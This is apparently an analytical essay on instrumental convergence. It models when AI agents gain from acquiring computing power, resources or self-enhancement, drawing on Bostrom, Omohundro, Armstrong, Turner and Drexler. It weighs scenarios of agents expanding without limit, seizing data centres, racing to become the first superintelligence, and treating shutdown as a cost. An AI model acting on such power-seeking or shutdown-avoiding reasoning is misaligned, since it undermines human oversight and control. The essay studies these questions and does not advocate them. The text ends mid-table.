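An agent can reason better and gain nothing if the mistakes it avoids would never have mattered. Bostrom's example is an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. It would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains, and the same for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and many use it to argue that a rational agent's beliefs must be consistent.

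Bostrom doesn't think the risk of a bookmaker exploiting inconsistent beliefs gives agents in general a strong reason to make their beliefs consistent. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of checking. Omohundro, by contrast, thinks self-improving machines will want to repair any irrationality that someone might exploit in the future, even if nobody is exploiting it now.

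Bostrom's argument is stronger here. If there is one chance in a thousand that a bookmaker will turn up and take 20 points, repairing the inconsistency is worth 0.02 points, and an agent that loses 10 points for each block of thought shouldn't use one on it. Omohundro's resource balance principle has the same implication, because an agent following it allocates few resources to anything that is rarely relevant and has little effect when it is. Inconsistent beliefs might also lead to bad decisions with no bookmaker involved, and the agent would then have a stronger reason to correct them the more important those decisions were.

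Bostrom notes that in standard models information never has a negative value, since an agent can ignore what it doesn't need. This claim assumes, among other things, that other agents can't see what the agent knows, and it leaves out the resources needed to maintain intelligence. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence, and might prefer less of it if it takes up storage or processing power. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

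## How many future decisions the improvement must serve

After a sea squirt settles on a rock, it digests part of its brain, which it has little use for because it has few decisions left to make. An agent deciding whether to buy a processor has to estimate how many decisions it has left. In the earlier example, a processor that cost 1,000 points and added 16.25 points to each decision took 62 decisions to recover its cost. That calculation weighted later decisions the same as earlier ones, and it ignored the chance that the processor would fail or someone would switch the agent off before then.

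### The acquisition condition

Suppose an improvement adds g points to every decision it serves. The agent gets all of g from its next decision. It may value the gain from the decision after that less, by a discount factor δ, which is 1 if the agent cares about both decisions equally and smaller if it prefers earlier gains. There is also only a probability p that the improvement will still be serving the agent's goal by then, so the second gain is worth δ × p × g today. Both factors apply twice by the third decision, so the third gain is worth (δp)² × g. In general, if t counts the decisions from 0, the gain from decision t is worth (δp)^t × g.

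The improvement is worth getting if these gains add up to more than it takes to get it:

g × [1 + δp + (δp)² + … + (δp)^(T−1)] > K + L

This is the *acquisition condition*. K is the price. L is the agent's expected loss from things going wrong, such as the probability of a botched installation multiplied by the harm it would do. T is the number of decisions within the agent's *horizon*, the period in which the improvement can still serve the agent's goal. The formula assumes that every decision benefits equally and that δ and p never change, which real agents can't count on.

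Suppose two improvements from the running example each have a price of 200 points, and L is zero. The chip that halves the loss from each block of thought is worth 16.25 points per decision. Room for a third block on a machine that has room for two is worth 2.5 points per decision. If the agent doesn't discount and nothing can go wrong, the chip's total gains first exceed its price at the 13th decision, when they reach 211.25 points. The extra room breaks even at the 80th decision and leaves the agent better off from the 81st.

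Discounting and risk lengthen the wait, and they can make it endless:

| Combined factor δp | Decisions needed at 16.25 each | Decisions needed at 2.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 161 |
| 0.95 | 19 | never pays |
| 0.92 | 51 | never pays |
| 0.90 | never pays | never pays |

"Never" is possible because, when δp is below 1, the terms shrink and even an endless series of gains adds up to only g/(1 − δp). At δp = 0.90, the chip's gains total at most 162.5 points, however many decisions the agent makes. For an agent with endless decisions ahead, δp has to exceed about 0.919 for the chip to be worth 200 points, and 0.9875 for the extra room.

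These thresholds are easier to understand if the agent doesn't discount. An improvement with a 90 per cent chance of lasting from each decision to the next then serves ten decisions on average, which is too few to justify the chip because it needs more than 12.3. Mild discounting and a small risk of losing the improvement can also rule out a purchase together when neither would alone. Over an endless future, the chip is worth about 406 points with only a discount factor of 0.96, and 325 with only a 0.95 chance of lasting from each decision to the next. With both, it is worth about 185, so the agent shouldn't buy it.

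A single decision can justify the price if enough depends on it, but no decision in the running example is that important. Even a computer that removed all loss from thinking would add only 42.5 points to each decision, so it would take five decisions to cover the price of 200.

### Benefits that last forever

When Omohundro promised "better performance forever" from a more efficient algorithm, he set T to infinity and, in effect, δp to 1. The left side of the acquisition condition then grows without limit, so the total gain from any improvement, however small, eventually exceeds any finite amount given up to acquire it. For example, an algorithm that added a hundredth of a point per decision would make up for a loss of 200 points after 20,000 decisions. On these assumptions, an agent only has to check that a change is an improvement and hardly needs to consider what it must give up to get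 it.

In his 2013 version, Omohundro is more careful and promises benefits only "over the lifetime of a system". But a lifetime may be short, and 80 decisions would not be enough to make a third block worth having. He also argues that the sooner a system makes such improvements, the more it gains from them. This holds whether the lifetime is finite or endless. An agent with 20 decisions left would gain a net 125 points by buying the chip, but it would lose 5 if it waited until it had only 12 left. So an agent should gradually lose interest in improving itself as it nears the end of its horizon. If prices are falling, even a long-lived agent may do better to wait, since delaying the purchase by one decision loses it 16.25 points but might save it more than that on the price.

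Self-improvement can also shorten the useful life of earlier improvements, so an agent that expects rapid progress has less reason to buy an improvement that progress will make obsolete. Omohundro expects systems to keep redesigning themselves as they acquire resources. Suppose a chess robot knows it will replace its search algorithm after ten more decisions, whatever it does today. A new algorithm bought now for 200 points would add only 162.5 points over those ten decisions, so the robot should keep the old one until then. If the later algorithm were built on the earlier one, some of the benefit would carry over and the purchase might be worthwhile.

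### Three horizons

An improvement serves a goal only while the goal still has something to gain, the agent is still acting on it, and the improvement still works. The chess robot has no limit on any of these, since it wants to win games without end, nobody has set a date for switching it off, and its better algorithm never goes out of use. For most agents, the three periods differ in length. A robot might care about chess for the next hundred years, expect its owner to run it for another 500 games, and be considering a processor that will wear out after ten games. If it makes one relevant decision per game, T is ten, because the processor wears out first.

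*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, describes a superintelligent agent called Sia who wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Because her goal is so limited, she has no need to enhance her own mind or collect resources, and doing either would delay the milk.

The example combines a short horizon with a task that Sia can already do well. Suppose instead that the trip takes 20 minutes and that an hour spent on better route-planning would halve it. For a single quart of milk, Sia would spend an hour to save ten minutes. If she had to fetch milk every day and the work delayed only the first delivery, she would recover the hour after six trips and save time overall from the seventh. If she could do the work overnight, with nobody waiting, even one trip might justify it. Small changes to an errand can therefore give a superintelligent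 agent a reason to enhance itself that it may otherwise lack.

An improvement may keep serving an agent's goal after the agent itself is gone. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves, so they may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Where programs can swap memories and download skills, he suggests, an agent's survival might consist largely in the survival of its goal. An agent due to be shut down tomorrow could therefore gain from an improvement if a successor inherits both the improvement and the goal. If the successor has a different goal, only the decisions made before the shutdown count. Whether an agent can pass on its goal intact is a separate problem.

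Copies also change how quickly an improvement makes up for the points given up to get it. If 13 copies of the agent with the same goal each face a decision today, an algorithm that gains each of them 16.25 points makes up for 200 points at once, since they can all run it. They can't all use one processor in the same way. An agent with many copies therefore has more reason to work on its software than to buy hardware, at least where the hardware helps only the copy that owns it.

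Bostrom's sea squirt example shows that an ability can stop being useful during an animal's lifetime. The acquisition condition therefore has a counterpart for abilities an agent already has. A brain uses energy every day, and once it no longer improves behaviour enough to justify that energy, the animal does better without it, however much energy it took to grow. The sea squirt loses its brain because it evolved to, without reasoning about the tradeoff, so the example is evidence about when an ability is worth keeping but not about how agents reason.

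An agent in the sea squirt's position would have reason to reduce its computing capacity. Few arguments about self-improvement cover this possibility, perhaps because their examples are agents whose hardest decisions are always still to come.

### Discounting and the distant future

Bostrom considers the objection that an agent that discounts the future will eventually find it no longer worthwhile to acquire more resources. He takes the most extreme case, a superintelligence that spreads through space using self-replicating probes. Because the speed of light limits its expansion, its resources grow only as some power of the time elapsed. Exponential discounting eventually outpaces any such growth, so the resources it will gain in the very distant future are worth almost nothing to it now.

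Bostrom replies that there is no such date, because the agent also discounts the resources it would use. Launching one more probe a hundred million years from now would bring in resources worth almost nothing today, but the resources used to launch it are also worth almost nothing today. The same discount factor shrinks both, "modulo a constant factor".

Some algebra shows how much this reply establishes. Suppose the agent will pay K at a time s periods from now, and that after a further delay of d periods the improvement arrives, bringing gains worth B at that moment. Today the whole plan is worth

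δ^s × (δ^d × B − K)

Bostrom is right that the factor δ^s can't turn a good plan into a bad one, because it is positive however far away the payment is. But δ^d remains inside the brackets, where it multiplies the benefit and not the cost. It is part of the constant that he sets aside, and it can determine whether the plan is good or bad.

With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, one decision in each period and an endless future, the chip's gains are worth 325 points when it arrives. If it arrives nine periods after the agent pays, they are worth about 205 points at the time of payment, and the agent should buy. If it arrives after ten periods, they are worth about 195, and the agent shouldn't. The answer doesn't depend on when the payment is due. A risk that the chip never arrives, or that the agent is gone by then, has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

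The delay between spending resources on a probe and gaining resources from it could be very long. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, a probe that takes a thousand years to reach its target must bring in about 23,000 times the resources spent on it. At a tenth of a per cent, 2.7 times is enough. A probe that can copy itself might bring in far more than 23,000 times, so discounting at these rates doesn't refute Bostrom's prediction, but the prediction depends on how productive probes are and how patient the agent is. Bostrom also supposes that the agent might build later probes from resources it acquired shortly before. If those resources lie at the edge of its territory, each probe has to travel only from there to the next region. If every probe had to start from home, the delay would grow with each new region, and a discounting agent might well stop expanding.

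Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom lists reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology, including a discount rate so high that it "strongly discourages investment". This is consistent with his reply about the probes, because discounting counts against improvements whose benefits come long after the investment, but does not make an agent lose interest in an improvement merely because it would acquire it late.

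### Computing now for problems expected later

An agent can also prepare for later decisions with the hardware it already has. In *Principles and applications of continual computation*, Horvitz (2001) observes that most of the world's computers spend most of their time waiting. Theories of problem solving usually cover only the time from when a system receives a problem to when it answers. Horvitz proposes that the system use the idle time between problems to work on ones it has not yet received.

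He defines the expected value of precomputation as the sum, over all possible future problems, of the value of computing ahead on each problem multiplied by the probability that it will arrive. If the aim is to minimize the next delay, the best policy is for the system to solve the most probable problem first, then the next most probable, and so on, however long each would take.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the next problem will take ten minutes and a 40 per cent chance that it will be a different one that takes two. A system with five idle minutes saves three minutes on average if it spends them all on the long problem, but only 2.6 if it finishes the short one first and spends the rest on the long one. Where delay does more harm for some problems than for others, as in emergency medicine, the system weights each probability by the harm a minute's delay would do.

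Idle time also changes when an agent should stop thinking. In the running example, each block loses the agent 10 points, and it stops after three. If those 10 points are the harm done by keeping someone waiting, a block run before anyone is waiting loses nothing. Horvitz shows that each block the agent would have run anyway then saves the delay it would have caused, here 10 points, and each further block adds however much it improves the decision. Four idle blocks are therefore worth 10 + 10 + 10 + 6.25, or 36.25 points, if the decision is certain to come, and half that if the chance is 50%.

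Horvitz allows for several future periods, with results kept in memory from one to the next and a parameter that discounts the more distant ones. He also works out when a system should interrupt its preparation for one problem to start on another that would gain more per minute. Switching has a cost, and it pays only if

expected idle time remaining > cost of switching ÷ difference between the two rates of gain

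If switching loses 30 points and the new problem gains 5 points a minute instead of 3, the system should switch only if it expects more than 15 minutes of idle time. This is the simplest form of the acquisition condition, with minutes in place of decisions, because the gain from future use must exceed the one-off loss.

Unlike the stopping rule for a single decision, continual computation gives an agent a reason to keep computing when it has no decision to make. The agent may not need a larger machine to do this, since a system that prepares overnight can get through a busy morning on hardware that would otherwise have been too slow. Horvitz notes that a system can also stop work on its current problem early to prepare for future ones, but gains nothing by doing so if it will have enough idle time to prepare for all of them anyway. However, an agent that can always think of another problem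 worth preparing for will seldom have spare capacity.

Some recent agents built on language models work along these lines. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, which uses the time between a user's messages to predict what the user will ask next. After scheduling a project review, for example, it might gather progress figures for the meeting. ProAct scores each predicted need by its relevance, its timeliness, how much the agent doesn't yet know, and how much the work would add to what is already in memory. It pursues only the needs that score above a threshold.

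Hu and colleagues tested it in 200 simulated scenarios. It completed the tasks in an average of 6.91 turns of conversation, compared with 8.11 for an agent that only responded to requests, and made 28.1 per cent fewer unsupported statements. The scenarios favour this approach because Hu and colleagues designed them so that earlier requests would make some later ones predictable. Real users may be harder to predict, and the value of preparing for a request is proportional to the chance that it comes.

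*IdleSpec* (2026) applies the idea over a much shorter horizon. While an agent waits for the result of its last action, it drafts several plans for its next step, then uses the result to choose among them or write a better one.

### How long deployed agents run

Most agents in use have a short horizon, measured by how long they work before they stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half the turns of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted less than about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turn in every thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell back somewhat. An hour spent arranging a faster computer would be wasted on nearly all of these turns.

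These figures understate the horizon in some ways. One conversation can contain many turns, and a faster model finishes the same work in less time. Agents also often stop before the job is finished. When Claude stopped itself in the sample Anthropic examined, it did so 35 per cent of the time to offer the user a choice between approaches and 12 per cent of the time to ask for missing passwords or access. The company concludes that its models could work alone for longer than people let them.

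The tasks themselves can be large. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), OpenAI found that 25.6 per cent of a sample of individual users had given its Codex agent at least one job that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The agent may need much less time, but *Long-running Agents*, an essay on how to build such agents, cites more than 30 hours of autonomous programming in Anthropic's internal tests. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, published in November 2026, is a guide to building agents for tasks that take days or weeks, including time spent waiting for people and other systems. Waiting makes a task longer but adds no decisions that a faster processor could improve.

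What an agent carries from one task to the next matters as much as how long each task lasts. *Long-running Agents* distinguishes reasoning over many steps, running for a long time, and persisting as the same agent, and notes that real products tend to combine them. An agent could run for ten hours and keep nothing it learned for the next run. Another might work for a minute at a time for years and build up a memory that improves every later task. ProAct is closer to the second kind because it stores its findings and uses them in later conversations.

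Most agents are still idle between requests. The Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), a project with MIT, says that the usual software for running an agent leaves it "frozen until the next request" or wakes it on a schedule to go through a fixed checklist. Headlong instead keeps the agent generating thoughts in a continuous loop about whatever it finds interesting, and treats a message from a person as one more thing to notice. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), relaying a report from Wired, says that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing, but had not released, a persistent mode for Codex. The agent would keep working until someone put it to sleep, and would set itself follow-up tasks from one session to the next.

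Such an agent is much more like Omohundro's robot, because an improvement it makes tonight could still be useful to it next month. Its horizon would still depend on its goal. If the goal is to finish one user's project, the horizon ends with the project, even if the agent keeps running.

The companies that run these agents already have long horizons. Anthropic drew its figures from millions of interactions, and a change that saved a thousandth of a point in each would offset 200 points after 200,000 interactions. An agent in a single 45-second turn would have the same reason to want that change only if its goal included the work done in all the other turns.

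## Whether the goal keeps rewarding better decisions

An agent can have millions of decisions ahead of it and gain nothing from making them better. Suppose a robot's only final goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it has made them. A new processor might run for another century, but the robot could use it only to check that the paperclips were really there. The case for acquiring computing power therefore requires that better decisions later on still advance the agent's goal. Omohundro's chess robot meets this requirement because it can always win another game.

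### Ceilings and finishing points

An agent has unbounded utility if there is no limit to the value it can assign to an outcome. For example, an agent that values each paperclip at one point has unbounded utility, because n paperclips are worth n points to it, however large n is. But a goal can have no end point even if utility has a limit. In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, one reader describes an agent that values n paperclips at n/(n + 1). Nine paperclips are worth 0.9 to this agent and 99 are worth 0.99. The value never reaches 1, so another paperclip always adds some value, though less each time.

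A *satiable goal*, such as making 32 paperclips, can be fully achieved. After that, more resources can only make the agent more certain that it succeeded. A *satisficing* agent, or satisficer, takes any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Satisficing is a way of choosing, and an agent could combine it with any of these goals.

Suppose each paperclip uses resources worth 0.0005 points to the agent. The table shows where four agents would stop if they always chose the best option and could count their paperclips perfectly. The logarithm in the second row grows forever, but more and more slowly.

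| Value of n paperclips | Ceiling | Stops at, if each costs 0.0005 | Stops at, if they are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | None | Never | Never |
| Natural logarithm of n + 1 | None | 1,999 | Never |
| n/(n + 1) | 1 | 44 | Never |
| 1 if n is at least 32, otherwise 0 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

All four agents have a reason to acquire something. As with computing capacity, an agent keeps acquiring only while the next unit is worth more than it takes to get. Unbounded utility is neither sufficient nor necessary for acquiring without limit. The agent in the second row has unbounded utility but eventually stops, while the agent in the third row never stops if paperclips are free, even though its utility is bounded.

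A ceiling also makes an agent more cautious. Another reader of Armstrong's post compares 20 paperclips for certain with a gamble that has a 90 per cent chance of an astronomical number and a 10 per cent chance of none. An agent that values each paperclip equally takes the gamble. The agent with the n/(n + 1) formula values the certain 20 at about 0.95 and the gamble at just under 0.9, so it takes the 20. For the same reason, it might turn down a plan to seize vast amounts of hardware if the plan could fail and leave it with nothing.

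### Thirty-two paperclips

The agent in the last row of the table stops at 32 paperclips because it can't be wrong about the count. Bostrom considers an agent with the same goal that can be wrong. After making its paperclips, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specifications, and to correct any mistake. Bostrom concludes that even this agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost" to doing so.

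An example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose success scores 1 point and failure scores 0. The agent initially estimates a 1 per cent chance of failure. Each check finds and repairs most of any remaining mistakes, which cuts the remaining chance of failure by nine tenths. Each check also lowers the score by 0.0005 points.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
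| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

The agent runs two checks and stops. If checks carry no penalty, it never stops, even though all the checks after the second would together add only 0.0001 points.

Each tenfold cut in the penalty for checking leads the agent to run only one more check, so a millionfold cut would add six, for a total of eight. Complete certainty is worth just 0.01 points more to the agent than its initial confidence, so it would give up at most 0.01 points for a better computer to run checks on, however powerful.

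The downside of a check is less obvious for an agent that cares only about its paperclips. It doesn't mind using electricity, and once the paperclips exist it has no other use for its money. This is the best reason to take Bostrom's example seriously. But designers could make the agent care about something else too, such as leaving resources unused, and even if they didn't, risk would still count against checking. A check with one chance in 2,000 of ruining a paperclip beyond repair lowers the agent's expected score by 0.0005. A plan to take over a data centre lowers it by the same amount if it has one chance in 2,000 of provoking people to destroy the robot and everything it has made.

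An agent with a satiable goal therefore keeps acquiring computing power without limit only if the cost is zero or falls towards zero as fast as the gains do. Suppose the first check costs 0.0005 and the cost halves each time. The agent still stops after two checks, because the third would cost 0.000125 and gain only 0.00009. If the cost falls tenfold each time, the agent never stops.

The example also assumes that every check can catch mistakes the earlier ones missed. If a faulty camera has miscounted the paperclips, using it a thousand more times wouldn't remove any real doubt. The agent might gain more from using a different camera, or from better understanding how its own perception could fail. A satiable goal can thus give an agent some reason for cognitive enhancement, but the improvement can't be worth more than the doubt it removes.

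### A small region and distant matter

Bostrom makes a similar argument about the agent that cares only about its home planet but builds computers from distant matter to manage the planet. The agent could also use the matter to defend the planet, and Bostrom thinks the expansion might continue indefinitely even with steeply diminishing returns.

There are so many ways to arrange a planet that the agent might never find the best one, but there is a limit to how good any arrangement can be. Suppose the best arrangement is worth 100 points, the agent's present plan is worth 90, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the remaining gap. The first increase adds 5 points, and later ones add 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. If the agent loses 1 point for each increase, it stops after three, with a thousand times its original computing power and most of the universe untouched.

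Bostrom's agent builds and launches one self-reproducing probe, and the probe's copies carry out the rest of the expansion, so the agent doesn't give up points for each increase separately. If the launch lowers its score by 1 point and all the extra computing could add at most 10, the agent launches. The expansion then continues through stages that would not have been worth a point each.

This works only if making the copies sacrifices almost nothing the agent cares about. A colony that grows by copying itself might go wrong and become a rival. Bostrom recognises this kind of danger when he says that a superintelligence unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. Suppose each stage of expansion multiplies computing power by ten and carries a one in a thousand chance of losing the home planet. That risk lowers the agent's expected score by about 0.1 points,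 so the agent would want the probes to stop after six stages. Distance also limits what the computers can contribute, since an answer worked out 50,000 light years away takes 50,000 years to reach the planet.

Defence may be a better reason than better planning for open-ended expansion. Better planning can add at most 10 points in this example, most of them early. If the agent might meet an enemy of any size, each addition to its defences could protect the whole planet. But Bostrom grants that an agent without easy ways of acquiring resources may often do better not to invest in getting more, and that one that arrives after its rivals may find nothing left to colonise.

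### Becoming the first superintelligence

The value of computing power can also jump instead of tapering off. Bostrom's strongest claim for cognitive enhancement is therefore about an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence. An enhancement that gave this agent a decisive advantage over everyone else would be worth far more than a series of slightly better everyday decisions.

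Suppose the first superintelligence could make 10^30 paperclips, any other agent could make a million, and an enhancement would raise an agent's chance of being first from 10 to 11 per cent. If the agent values each paperclip at one point, the enhancement is worth about 10^28 points. If it values n paperclips at n/(n + 1) points, a million paperclips would already give it more than 0.999998 points, so the enhancement is worth only about a hundred-millionth of a point. Both agents always value an extra paperclip. Bostrom's conclusion therefore follows only if "fairly unbounded" means that the agent's utility is still growing substantially at the scale of what it could win.

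The agent must also be close enough to the front that an available enhancement could affect its chance of being first. Otherwise, an enhancement is valuable only for improving the agent's ordinary decisions.

An agent with a satiable goal might still join the race to protect what it has achieved from rivals. If there were a 20 per cent chance that a rival superintelligence would melt down the 32 paperclips, an enhancement that removed the danger would be worth 0.2 points, 20 times as much as complete certainty about the count. The agent would have this strong motive only while the threat lasted.

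### Agents that accept good enough

A satisficer seems less likely to want everything. Armstrong describes one that values each paperclip at one point and is content with an expected utility of 9. It reaches that level once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten paperclips.

Armstrong argues that if this agent can modify itself, it can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. A maximiser does at least as well on average as a satisficer with the same utility function, because the satisficer sometimes settles for less. So a satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for meeting its target could instead become a maximiser and leave the strategy to its new self. Armstrong expects it to rewrite itself when that is simpler than carrying out the strategy. He concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous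 as maximisers unless their designers rule out such moves very carefully.

The argument shows that becoming a maximiser would be good enough for a satisficer, but not that a satisficer would prefer to become one, since it is indifferent between all options that meet its target. Armstrong agreed in the discussion that the agent would need some way of breaking ties. If the agent picks whatever takes the least effort, a robot standing next to a paperclip machine will press the machine's button, while a robot with a much harder target might find it easier to rewrite itself.

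One reader gave an example of a satisficer that has to change. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and could expect nine, which meets her target. Armstrong added the example to his post. Other readers replied that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could commit to a whole plan before the toss. With a target of 8.5, she would have had no reason to rewrite herself or commit to a plan. The example supports only the claim that a satisficer would improve itself enough to reach a target slightly beyond its reach, which may take very little improvement.

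Some readers thought Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. His agent would be content with one chance in 10^100 of getting 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten. A more natural satisficer would place no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, so it would prefer nine for certain to a gamble worth almost nothing to it. It would not want to become a paperclip maximiser, which would take the gamble. But this agent is already a maximiser, with a goal that can be fully met, so if checking has no drawback it will count its nine paperclips for ever. Armstrong thought the rest of the disagreement was about words. Both definitions leave the designer with a problem, since the behaviour of Armstrong's agent depends on how it breaks ties and that of the alternative depends on the drawbacks of checking.

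Armstrong also considered requiring the agent never to let its expected utility fall below the target after reaching it. He thought such an agent would then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no bad news could lower its expected utility. The agent would therefore have a reason to reduce its mental abilities instead of improving them.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) describe a satisficer that chooses with equal probability among all the options that reach a threshold. They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player either dies at once to a ghost or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. They assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in all six possible orders and set the threshold at 3, so two outcomes always reach it.

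| | Orders that favour survival | Orders that favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the four ties, death is one of the two acceptable outcomes, and the satisficer chooses it half the time. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result of this kind. Suppose one set of options contains n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of the single outcome of dying. Then at least n times as many orders favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They describe an agent as seeking power when it moves to a position from which it could do well on a wide range of goals, usually because it can reach many outcomes from there. Acquiring computers could be a way of seeking power in this sense.

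The satisficer has no preference for power, however. Averaged over the six orders, it survives two thirds of the time, exactly as often as a player who ignores the values and picks an outcome at random. It chooses randomly among acceptable plans, so if 99 out of 100 involved buying hardware, it would buy hardware 99 per cent of the time without preferring those plans to the other one. A satisficer that chose the acceptable plan using the least hardware would lose this tendency. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about agents whose choices depend only on expected utility wouldn't apply to it, because its choices also depend on how much hardware each plan uses.

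### Tasks with limits on time and resources

Designers might also avoid the problem by giving the system a limited task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against broad readings of instrumental convergence. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a superintelligent system can have the goal of finishing one small job. Drexler's example is Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate a given sentence. A far more intelligent translator could have the same goal. If a task is limited in scope and duration, acquiring resources for the long term would waste effort, so the better the designers optimise the system, the less of this it will do. Drexler compares such a system to a racing car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers optimised it for something else.

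He thinks essentially all practical tasks have such limits or could have them, including improving AI. One system can design translation software, another can train it, and the finished product can translate, each within a budget and a deadline. AI could then improve AI without any of these systems having the goal of improving itself.

Drexler also recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointing out to him, in about 1990, that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead an agent to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Similarly, an agent that wanted the best possible translation of one sentence, with no deadline or limit on resources, might want a planet full of computers. A narrow subject is therefore not enough to keep an agent from seeking vast resources, and Drexler's argument works best where the objective also penalizes resource use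 and side effects. This has the same effect as penalizing the paperclip agent for each check.

Limits of this kind still allow a system to acquire some computing power. A system with two hours to finish a job might spend ten minutes renting more computers if they would save it an hour. But it would have no reason to keep them afterwards.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that hard objectives reward tenacity, and that a mind without tenacity could hardly match what humanity has achieved in science and engineering. This gives a reason to doubt that systems with modest aims would be enough. The argument is plausible for a problem that takes thousands of failed attempts, but an agent can be tenacious about a task and still stop when it is done. The essay also credits much of humanity's progress to tenacious institutions, and an institution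 can pursue a project for decades through employees who each do a limited job. Drexler proposes to organise AI systems in much the same way.

A more serious difficulty is that a system may not learn the limits its designers intended. If every task in training takes an hour, a system whose goal is to do its best within the hour may behave just like one whose goal is to get the task done however long it takes. They would behave differently only if someone gave them more time.

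Limits on each task also don't limit the total resources used across all tasks. Drexler accepts that an economy full of bounded AI services would still improve its technology and acquire resources, because competition would push it to. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, to distinguish them from a single agent's plans. His argument is about what individual systems would pursue, so it is compatible with the world building ever more data centres.

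Not everyone will choose bounded tasks, either. Drexler imagines someone giving a learning system access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might crash a power grid to profit from a bet that share prices would fall. The objective has no deadline or finishing point, and each extra dollar counts for as much as the last.

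## What acquisition costs, and what the theorems assume about it

A system that valued each additional dollar as much as the last would be better off with a billion dollars, but it might still do better not to pursue them. Gallow, for example, says that a billion dollars might help him get what he wants, but that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the money less than the time it would take to make it, and he might fail anyway.

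Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that resources, technology and cognitive enhancement would be useful to almost any agent. The second is that almost any agent would be rational to pursue them. Gallow objects that inferring the second from the first, as the thesis does, ignores what the pursuit requires, how likely it is to fail and what else the agent could do. People who say that an agent "will have an incentive" to get more computers may mean either claim, so they can easily argue for the first and conclude the second.

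Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly distinguishes Goal Realization (some things would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals) from Goal Pursuit (a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things). He emphasizes agents that have several goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't have these other concerns, but even it might do better to spend the time on chess, as Gallow points out.

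### What an agent gives up

An improvement is worth acquiring only if it yields more than it costs and more than any other use of the same resources. Suppose the agent from the running example has 100 decisions left and can buy the chip that halves its loss from each block of thought. The chip costs 1,000 points and adds 16.25 points to each decision, so buying it nets the agent 625 points if all goes well. Each row of the table adds one complication to this case.

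| Complication | Net gain from buying |
|---|---|
| None | 625 |
| Installing the chip makes the agent miss ten decisions | −112.5 |
| There is a 40 per cent chance that the chip never works | −25 |
| There is a 10 per cent chance that people object and switch the agent off at once | −112.5 |
| Buying the chip damages something else the agent values at 700 points | −75 |

Any one of these turns a good purchase into a bad one. Missing ten decisions is so harmful because the agent was already netting 57.5 points on each. An agent that is doing well has more to lose from an interruption or a risk of being stopped altogether.

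The reactions of others are hard to estimate. Gallow notes that having more options than everyone else can breed resentment and competition. Bostrom accepts that other powerful agents complicate the case for acquisition in ways that nobody yet fully understands. People might also react well. A company that buys a computer from a willing seller earns the seller's goodwill, which is one reason to expect agents to pay for hardware when they can.

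How much an agent's other values hold it back depends on how strong those values are and whether it acts on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The exchange is evidence that a language model can recognise a harm that its instructions don't mention, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real laboratories and a deadline.

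### Renting, asking and delegating

An agent can often get the benefit of a better computer without owning one. For example, cloud companies rent out processors by the hour. Suppose the agent could rent the chip for 5 points per decision instead of buying it for 1,000. It would gain a net 11.25 points per decision without spending any points in advance.

| Decisions left | Net gain from buying | Net gain from renting |
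|---|---|---|
| 50 | −187.5 | 562.5 |
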